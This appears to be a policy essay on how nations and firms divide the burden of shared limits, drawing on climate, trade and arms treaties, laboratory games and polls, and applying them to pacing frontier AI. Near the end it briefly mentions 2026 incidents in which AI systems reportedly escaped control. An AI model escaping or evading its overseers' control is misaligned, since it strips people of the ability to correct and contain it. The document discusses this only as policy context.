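The European Union divided its 8 per cent cut unevenly among its members. Germany accepted a cut of 21 per cent, helped by the closure of East German industry, while Portugal could raise its emissions by 27 per cent. This left poorer members room to grow. These governments bargained with each other constantly over budgets, farming and trade, so a country that gave way on emissions could hope for a concession on another issue. The United States and China had no comparable arrangement.

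The Kyoto Protocol's penalties did little to bind its members. Canada was far above its emissions target when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Withdrawing spared it from buying permits to cover the excess, and the other members could not stop it from leaving.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped bargaining over each other's targets and let each country choose its own pledge, which it should strengthen over time. The agreement took four years to negotiate but entered into force within a year of its adoption, and nearly every country joined. Rich countries also renewed a promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, which they first met in 2022.

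The Paris Agreement let countries choose their own pledges, which made it easy to join but also easy to do little. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that only 57 of the 194 parties had filed their new pledges by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The United States has withdrawn, rejoined and withdrawn again. Together, the pledges also fall short of the agreement's temperature goal. Paris shows that countries can avoid a dispute over shares by letting each one set its own, but then no country is responsible for making up the shortfall.

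### Trade rounds

Trade negotiators could bargain over thousands of tariffs separately. In 1947, at the first round of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), 23 countries exchanged about 45,000 tariff concessions in under seven months. A government usually asked for a lower tariff on a product its country was the main supplier of, and offered a cut of similar value on another product. All members then received the lower tariffs. In each country, exporters who expected to gain supported the government against industries that expected to lose.

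Governments also kept the hardest subjects, such as farm products and textiles, largely outside the rules for four decades. Unwise concessions seldom did severe harm, because a government could temporarily restore protection if imports surged, though it might owe the exporting countries compensation.

The trade rounds lasted longer as they took on more members and subjects. The Kennedy Round took three years, and the Uruguay Round, with more than 120 participants, took seven and a half. The Uruguay Round is also the best-known case of issue linkage in trade. Developing countries accepted patent rules that mostly benefited firms in rich countries, and rich countries agreed to end their textile quotas. Countries had a strong reason to accept the whole package, because the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT and extend its benefits only to those that did.

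The timing favoured the rich countries. Most developing countries had to apply the patent rules after five years, while importers had ten years to lift their textile quotas and could leave 49 per cent of the trade under quota until the final day. The next round, which began in Doha in 2001 and was supposed to address such complaints, never produced a full agreement. By then, members could keep most of what they had won without conceding anything more.

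### The naval ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. They met with France and Italy in Washington from November 1921 to February 1922, and all five agreed to limit the total tonnage of their largest warships. The United States and Britain each received 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

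Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Naval planners on both sides believed that a fleet lost strength as it crossed the Pacific, and that the extra ten percentage points would give Japan a good chance of defeating the American fleet near Japan. American codebreakers learned from Japan's telegrams that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if it had to, so the Americans refused to go above that.

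In return, the Americans and the British promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without such bases, a fleet that crossed the ocean would have nowhere nearby to repair and refuel. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a nearly new battleship that the first American proposal would have scrapped. These concessions hurt the two larger navies less than extra Japanese tonnage would have, and they gave Japan much of the local security it had sought from the higher ratio.

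The ratio held for the life of the treaty, but many Japanese officers regarded it as a humiliation. A second treaty, in 1930, gave Japan better ratios for some smaller ships. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. As Finke explains, any member could end the first treaty after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. In 1934, Japan demanded equal limits. When the other members refused, Japan gave notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

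The unequal ratio may not have caused the treaty's end. Japan had also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations by then, and a government with those aims might have rejected any ratio. Leaving the treaty did not improve Japan's position. The United States had much more industry and in 1940 approved a 70 per cent expansion of its navy, which Japan could not match. The officers who had accepted 60 per cent had understood that Japan would do worse without a treaty.

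### Nuclear weapons: who gives up what first

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. Inspectors would have wide access, and no country could veto penalties for a violation. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and would discuss controls later.

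The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its weapons programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The American side offered civilian nuclear energy as a shared benefit, but that did not compensate the Soviet Union for staying behind during the transition. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

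The order of the steps mattered because each side doubted that the other would complete the later ones, which is a commitment problem. But even a better schedule might not have produced a deal, because Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms, and Washington may have preferred its monopoly to any arrangement that Moscow could accept.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 preserved an existing inequality. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, and all other members had to forgo them. In exchange, the others received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare their competitors. The United States and Britain then offered to open their own civilian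 plants to inspectors, a small concession that partly met the complaint.

The main negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years, and the treaty's duration was among the hardest issues. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, it divided the United States and the Soviet Union from the countries without nuclear weapons. The superpowers eventually compromised on a term of 25 years. The end date gave the weaker side some leverage, because the five nuclear-weapon states would need its consent again in 1995. The weaker side lost that leverage when the members made the treaty permanent that year.

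The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 190 members, by Finke's count, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India called the division between the five recognised nuclear powers and the rest discriminatory. Ninety-five countries have signed a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and none of them has any. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. By that account, the unequal status was part of the purpose. Most countries stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway, probably because they also benefited from their neighbours not having the bomb.

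### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that when states fail to reach an arms agreement, the reason is usually the risk that inspectors will learn how to defeat the state they are checking, rather than a dispute over shares. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to deter cheating without endangering the inspected state.

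For short periods, leaving out discounting, a state in their model has no reason to cheat if

(a + m × (1 − a)) × R ≥ a × G − k

Here a is the chance that secret arming succeeds within the period, and m is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward the state would lose if caught, G is how much better off it would be if it armed successfully than if it were caught, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose a is 10 per cent, G is 30 points, k is 1 point and R is 4 points. To deter an attempt, m must then be at least 44 per cent. There is no deal if monitoring that good would also tempt the other side to attack.

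Coe and Vaynman ask only whether the monitoring side could offer a large enough reward, so they set aside how the parties divide the gains. But the division affects how much monitoring a deal needs. If the monitoring side could give 4 points but gave only 2, cheating would be unprofitable only if detection were certain. Terms less generous to the inspected state therefore require more intrusive inspections, which that state has more reason to refuse.

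Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, in the open, and Britain's navy thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection because it would have exposed how low its military stocks were, and France would have learned that Britain's guarantee against a German attack was worth little.

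Similar fears shaped Cold War arms talks. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easier to count. Mobile missiles were harder to watch. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles dropped an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time. They settled on narrower visits and a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

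The 1987 treaty is also evidence against the view that dividing the burden is the main difficulty. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, yet the two sides settled the level and scope of the limits while they were still arguing about inspections.

In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who learned enough about how it hid the programmes would also learn how to reach him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and the United States took this as proof of guilt.

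The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the obstacle important, but Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the figure does not measure how often the obstacle was decisive. States also bargain over which weapons to limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of such talks, and shows that the Nixon administration combined all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A state that proposes limiting the weapons in which its rival leads can be seeking a better share, even if the proposal looks like one about verification.

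The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, is even more sceptical. It doubts that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals, and complains that the United States tends to keep honouring agreements its opponents have broken. On this view, better inspections and fairer terms would not help much. The naval treaty is a partial counterexample, since it limited battleships, the most valued weapons of their day, although Japan left once its goals changed.

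### End dates, escape clauses and renegotiation

Most treaties are less famous and less permanent than these. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos studied 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, chosen at random from those registered with the United Nations. They date from 1925 to 2004, and more than two-thirds are from 1970 to 1999.

| Term of the agreement | Share of agreements with it |
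|---|---|
| End date, economic agreements | Over 80% |
| End date, environmental agreements | Just over 50% |
| Monitoring | Just over 50% |
| Right to withdraw | 70% |
| Escape clause, for temporary relief from obligations | 19% |
| No end date, escape clause or right to withdraw | About 6% |

The figures for withdrawal and escape come from Koremenos's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016). Only 13 agreements had none of the three kinds of flexibility in the last row. Koremenos also found that where members differed greatly in power, rules on monitoring and punishment often favoured the stronger members, as in the NPT, but weighted voting was uncommon.

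Adding an end date to an agreement helps when nobody knows who will gain. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states set end dates more often when the future benefits are uncertain and they dislike risk, and less often when renegotiating is expensive. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that the choice depends on the agreements and institutions already in place.

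The dispute behind the 1962 coffee agreement was unusually close to the one between a leader and a follower in AI. Exporting countries wanted quotas that would raise the price but disagreed over the shares. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large share of the market, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to catch up. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a limited term with renegotiation solved the problem, because every exporter could accept the first division for a few years. The exporters changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

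The United States, as the largest importer, paid more for coffee under this system. It joined because it feared that falling prices would destabilise its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War. It accepted the financial loss in exchange for greater security, but probably would not have done so indefinitely.

In 1989, before the Soviet Union collapsed, the members failed to agree on new shares and suspended the coffee quotas, and prices roughly halved within months. Koremenos treats the end of the quotas as a success, on the grounds that prices had stabilised and the Cold War was over, but the ending was less orderly than this suggests. Renegotiation had let the shares follow the market for a quarter of a century, but each time the members risked failing to agree.

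End dates also seem to shorten the first negotiation. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found in a random sample that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. Fearon's theory predicts that such agreements take longer. But governments may also choose permanent treaties for subjects that would take longer to negotiate anyway, so the end date may not explain the whole difference.

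All these samples contain only agreements that governments completed, so they leave out talks that failed and talks that nobody began because they looked hopeless. Koremenos gives the example of the United States and Cuba, whose decades of failed cooperation could not appear in her data. The cases in this section are even more selective, since people remember Montreal and Washington because they produced agreements. Most successful agreements are flexible, but this does not prove that flexibility would have rescued the failures. The record is better evidence of which terms governments will accept than of how likely they are to reach an agreement.

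### What carries over to AI

Gan points out that the successful agreements relied on terms the parties could check. Whether the United States and China could check a pause would depend on what it limited. Large data centres would be easier to check because, like battleships, they take months to build and are hard to hide. It would be harder to check what the chips inside them are computing, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, much as an interwar aircraft factory could build military or civilian planes.

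Governments could make compliance easier to check by limiting all large computing facilities, whatever their use. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, a ban on every mechanised vehicle, civilian or military. It would have been easy to police but would have ruined the civilian economy. An AI limit that broad would do much more economic damage than a limit on training alone.

An AI agreement would largely lack the Montreal Protocol's main advantage, which was that chemical firms could replace a banned product with a more expensive one that did the same job. A developer under a capability ceiling could sell only its existing models, because it has no safe equivalent of the forbidden one. A fund like Montreal's could cover measurable costs, such as inspections or idle equipment, but $240 million over three years would be small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars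 the AI industry invests each year.

Grace periods and notice periods would both work badly in an AI agreement. Montreal's grace period did little harm to rich countries, but on Gan's assumptions, even a one-year exemption would let the follower catch up with an AI leader that had stopped. Under the naval treaty, two years' notice gave the other navies time to begin building their own ships. Finke cites a recent frontier data centre that took about four months to build, so a state that gave notice could have new AI capacity running long before two years had passed.

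Trade limits on non-members would put some pressure on a country that needs foreign chips, but less on China, because the United States already restricts the chips that Chinese firms can buy and has less left to withhold. Pledges like those in the Paris Agreement would suit AI poorly, because a developer gains little from restraint unless its rivals show the same restraint.

The coffee agreement is the most useful precedent for setting the shares. A leader and a follower could accept unequal limits for a year or two and then revise them, without settling who should be ahead for good. But if they expected the next division to reflect how many chips each side had, both would have a reason to buy more chips before the talks. So the first agreement would have to limit chips as well, or fix in advance how the parties would revise the shares.

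## What experiments and surveys show

Researchers can repeat a laboratory game with different terms, but they can't rerun the Washington naval conference to see whether Japan would have stayed under a different ratio. The games most like a shared limit on AI come from climate research. In these games, a group has to reach a target together, each member would prefer the others to pay for it, and everyone may lose everything if the group falls short.

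### How much danger it takes

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120, which is €20 per player if split equally, the players keep whatever they have left. If it does not, they all lose that money with a probability they know from the start.

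Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

| Chance of losing everything | Average payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if all pay equal shares | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, players did better on average by keeping their money, so their failure is not surprising. At 50 per cent, keeping the money and contributing it paid the same on average. Only the 90 per cent game tests whether people cooperate when they clearly should. Half of the groups in that game failed, although success would have left each player with five times as much on average as keeping the money.

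Everyone in a group faced the same risk and knew what it was, but a leader and a follower may disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### What unequal starting positions do

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, played the game at 50 per cent risk with 240 students in Magdeburg. A computer set each player's payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players began the rounds in which they chose for themselves with €28 and the "rich" ones with €40. In half the groups, players also announced twice how much they meant to contribute. These pledges were not binding, but players mostly kept them.

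| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each cell had only ten groups, so these differences are suggestive at best. Even the rise from two successes to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

In the unequal version, rich and poor players have reason to disagree over how much each should pay. If all six players pay €14 in the seven free rounds, a rich player ends with €26 and a poor one with €14. If nobody pays, a rich player can expect €20 and a poor one €14. Equal payments therefore give the whole gain to the rich, and the poor have no financial reason to take part. If the rich instead pay €17 each and the poor €11, the group still reaches its target, and every player ends with €3 more than they could expect if nobody paid.

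In successful groups, rich and poor players each contributed about €20 over the whole game and so finished nearly level. The poor received the entire average gain, while the rich gained only the certainty of keeping their money. In failing groups, the rich contributed €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. The difference appeared in the first free round, when rich players paid €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that later failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early generosity by the rich was decisive, but they did not assign generosity at random, so some groups may simply have contained more cooperative people.

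Poorer players sometimes accept unfair terms. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the game with starting sums between €20 and €60 and a 90 per cent risk, and found that players with less money contributed a disproportionate share of the effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports the same pattern. Bargaining theory offers one explanation for the first result. At a 90 per cent risk, a player with €20 can expect only €2 if the group fails, and with such a weak outside option will accept terms that Tavoni's poor players could refuse.

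In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about mood and prospects improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but committed free riders ignored them. Domestic politics may favour hard bargainers. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. When countries elected representatives, they tended to choose selfish ones, who steadily contributed less than their share while fairer players made up most of the shortfall. This works for a country only while others are willing to make up the difference, and if the United States and China both sent such negotiators, neither would have a fairer partner to do so.

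### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the games described so far, players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when they do not. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

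In some groups, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In others, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after the players had paid.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 14.4 chips | 15.6 chips |
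| Location of the threshold | 0 of 10 | 15.8 chips | 7.7 chips |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 15.5 chips | 8.0 chips |

The prices explain the collapse. If the threshold is 150 and each of the other players buys 15 chips, a player who buys none saves €6 but loses more than €15, so the player is better off keeping the pledge. If the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets a €0.05 return, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

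Negotiators of AI limits are in the second position, because they do not know which level of capability, or how much computing power, would make a system dangerous. If they behaved like these students, they would announce strict limits and then do about half of what they had promised. Agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be might help less than agreeing on where the danger starts. However, even the smallest possible loss in the experiment was large enough to justify cooperating, so Barrett and Dannenberg did not test what happens when governments doubt there is any serious danger.

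Warnings can restore some cooperation if they are precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* gave some six-player groups a signal during the game that narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. A narrow range improved cooperation, though not reliably, and a wide one did not. The AI incidents of 2026 resemble the wide signal, because they showed that systems can escape control but not where a safe limit would be. Negotiators could instead set their own limit, such as a compute threshold, with a known penalty for crossing it. States and firms would then have a definite threshold to coordinate on, provided they believed that the others would impose the penalty.

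The experiment also made sharing unusually easy. All ten players were identical, so an equal split of 150 was 15 each, and about half of the players in the first two versions bought exactly 15 chips. A leader and a follower have no such obvious number, because equal cuts, equal numbers of chips and equal lost sales would each give a different division.

### Why both sides think they are being fair

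After their game, Tavoni and colleagues asked players whether the rich players should contribute more. Ninety per cent of the poor players agreed, compared with 62 per cent of the rich ones, although a computer had assigned the roles at random.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein argued in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that such self-serving judgements cause deadlock. In their main experiment, pairs of students tried to settle a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Each student first guessed privately what the judge had awarded, and earned a bonus for a close guess. Students on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those on the driver's side. Pairs whose guesses were further apart settled less often, even though delay cost both sides money.

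The researchers then varied when the students learned their roles. When students knew their side before reading the case, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. In another experiment, asking each side to list the weaknesses in its own case reduced failures from 35 to 4 per cent. Babcock and Loewenstein found a similar bias among professionals. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania chose different neighbouring districts as the fair comparison for pay, and strikes were more common where their choices differed more.

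The standoffs Fearon describes end when one side learns that the other can hold out. That knowledge does not settle a dispute in which each side sincerely believes its own terms are fair. American negotiators might sincerely think compensation should be based on lost sales, while Chinese negotiators think it should be based on idle investment. The lawsuit experiment suggests that it would help to agree on a formula before anyone knows whom it will favour. This would be easier for AI firms than for the United States and China.

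### What students can stand in for

The success rates in these games do not show how likely an AI treaty is. Students who fail lose only some pocket money. They do not answer to voters or generals, and most of them will never deal with each other again. More important for AI, none of the games rewards getting ahead. A player who withholds money saves a few euros but gains no power over the others, while a developer that breaks a pause might gain a decisive lead. The games also enforce their own rules, so no player can cheat in secret.

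Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful. If people stop cooperating just because a threshold becomes uncertain, a treaty that relies on fear of an uncertain threshold probably needs some other support. Milinski defends the method on similar grounds in the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*. He concedes that real summits are far more complex but maintains that the game captures the basic interaction. Barrett and Dannenberg's data provide some evidence for this, since the structure of the game had a very large effect on behaviour while a player's taste for risk had no visible effect. The Pennsylvania evidence gives the lawsuit results better support outside the laboratory than the climate games have.

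### What voters say about slowing down

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026 in which 55 per cent called a slowdown a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent thought development was too fast.

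The Future of Life Institute also reported in 2025 that 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this figure. But that poll dates from May 2023 and asked a different question. It found that 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity.

Support for an outright ban is weaker. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, and most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no regulation. Question wording also affects support. In 2023, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, and between 58 and 61 per cent backed one. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, changed the wording to "some" leaders, it estimated support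 at 51 per cent.

Polls that mention no trade-off mostly measure concern, but support for safety persists when pollsters say it could mean losing the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters still preferred stricter rules. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent put safe development ahead of staying in front, and 23 per cent chose the reverse. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans who wanted AI to slow down also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China, two goals that a negotiator may have to choose between.

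Even the survey questions about China may not measure willingness to give up much, because most respondents who said they would risk the American lead may not have believed there was one. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026 only 12 per cent of Americans thought their country was ahead of China in AI, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead. It also found that 56 per cent of people over 64 considered American leadership extremely or very important, against 26 per cent of those under 30, and older people vote more.

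In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in four rich countries pairs of possible climate treaties, each with a stated monthly cost to households. Support fell as the cost rose and increased as more countries took part. Pollsters have rarely asked people how much income, how many jobs or how long a delay in new medicines they would accept in exchange for limits on AI.

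### Whether voters would accept a deal that helps a rival more

No published experiment seems to have varied the terms of an AI treaty to test whether voters would accept a rival gaining more than their own country. The closest substitute is research on trade. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim found in 2017 that some Americans preferred a trade policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. This preference is stronger than the relative-gains argument requires, because it did not depend on the partner gaining more than the United States. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier experiment on how people respond to different accounts of an AI arms race. Many respondents agreed both that their country should cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantage, and that it should invest more in military AI.

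Americans would be hard to persuade to accept side payments in technology. In October 2023, 71 per cent of them disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. American Compass, a conservative think tank, also found most Americans sceptical of sharing technology with China, although its respondents favoured closer economic cooperation over further separation. A payment in money or market access might therefore meet less resistance than one in chips.

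### What Chinese respondents say

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals that differed in whether they favoured innovation or safety, government or company control, and national or international rules. Across all countries, a proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. In China, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules. The exceptions were the two countries whose governments matter most for a shared limit. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

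China Brief's *Survey* (2024) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about a worldwide six-month pause. Thirty-five per cent agreed with it and 43 per cent disagreed. But 61 per cent rejected the claim that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The respondents were elite students surveyed more than two years before the incidents of 2026. They gave the researchers their WeChat IDs to receive payment, so some may have avoided answers that the authorities would dislike. This could have raised support for cooperation, which matches the government's position, but the low support for a pause is harder to explain that way.

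Chinese views on trade suggest how the public might judge an AI agreement with unequal terms. *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026), a Carter Center and Emory University survey of 2,506 people, found that respondents expected equal treatment from the United States and were willing to bear losses in a new trade war rather than capitulate. If they felt the same about AI, a pause that kept China in second place would be difficult to defend at home, even with compensation. The Chinese government could still accept one because it does not face competitive elections, but doing so would weaken its claim to be restoring the country's standing.

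### Exercises with decision-makers

The students and members of the public who take part in these studies would not be the ones negotiating a limit. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, degrees and senior jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, so polls of the public may overstate how strongly negotiators favour safety.

Role-playing exercises come closer to the actual setting. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI firms as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of the game. It reports that players often reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them intact, and that firms' interests frequently diverged from those of their governments. The evidence is facilitators' observations,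 without control groups or systematic variation in the terms on offer. The sessions can alert negotiators to problems they had not considered, but they cannot show whether dividing the gains differently would have kept an agreement together.

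## How AI firms have bargained over shared limits

Between July and December 2026, several AI firms offered to slow down or accept outside checks. They made most of these offers in public essays and posts, partly because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree in private on how fast to develop a product. A firm could describe the limit it wanted and wait to see who followed, but it could not easily trade concessions with its rivals.

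### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked for government support for an international effort to build tools to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a given capability level, in one country or worldwide. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a reader of the letter who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Another reader had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

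The letter proposed no particular limit, so it did not ask any firm to give up more than another. Employees of leading and trailing firms could both sign it without agreeing on which firms should hold back.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so the evaluators could check both the training process and the finished models. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed immediately to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did.

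Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. That would be true of an equal slowdown, which, like a pause, would have preserved the firms' ranking, keeping Anthropic near the top and the followers behind. Admitting outside evaluators, by contrast, burdens the leader most, because every firm that does so exposes its methods and the leader has the most worth copying.

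Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei, and that OpenAI had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Neither Altman nor Musk gave a particular rate of progress in his reply, and accepting one is much harder than endorsing a slowdown.

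On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as voluntary. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, which CNA lists:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
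- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for these controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

None of these milestones limits how fast a company may train models or how capable the models may become, so the companies' ranking stays much as it was. The main cost is paying staff and auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators, so they probably have less to add than a company starting from nothing. Nvidia gives up no chip sales. The companies also write their own internal standards, so the accord has some of the weakness of the Paris climate pledges, which countries set for themselves. Six firms signed within three weeks of Amodei's essay, which shows that they would accept common checks in principle but is much weaker evidence that they would accept a common limit.

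### What competitors may lawfully agree on

A joint slowdown might also hurt the firms' customers. In September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. If competitors slow down together, each can spend less on training without losing customers to a faster rival. Subscribers may then pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly. They also gain some protection from accidents, but so do non-subscribers.

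The suit's claims are allegations, and several chief executives endorsing the same essay does not prove that their companies made an agreement, but the suit does show the legal risk of going further. A legal analysis on Mondaq cites four current and former antitrust officials who all doubt that AI firms need a special antitrust exemption.

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that it could protect existing firms from new competitors.
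- Lina Khan, a former chair of the same agency, argued that existing law already covers dangerous products and makes no exception for AI.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the existing rules could accommodate cooperation on safety. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a specific concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who led that division earlier, said that firms do not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate work together on safety.

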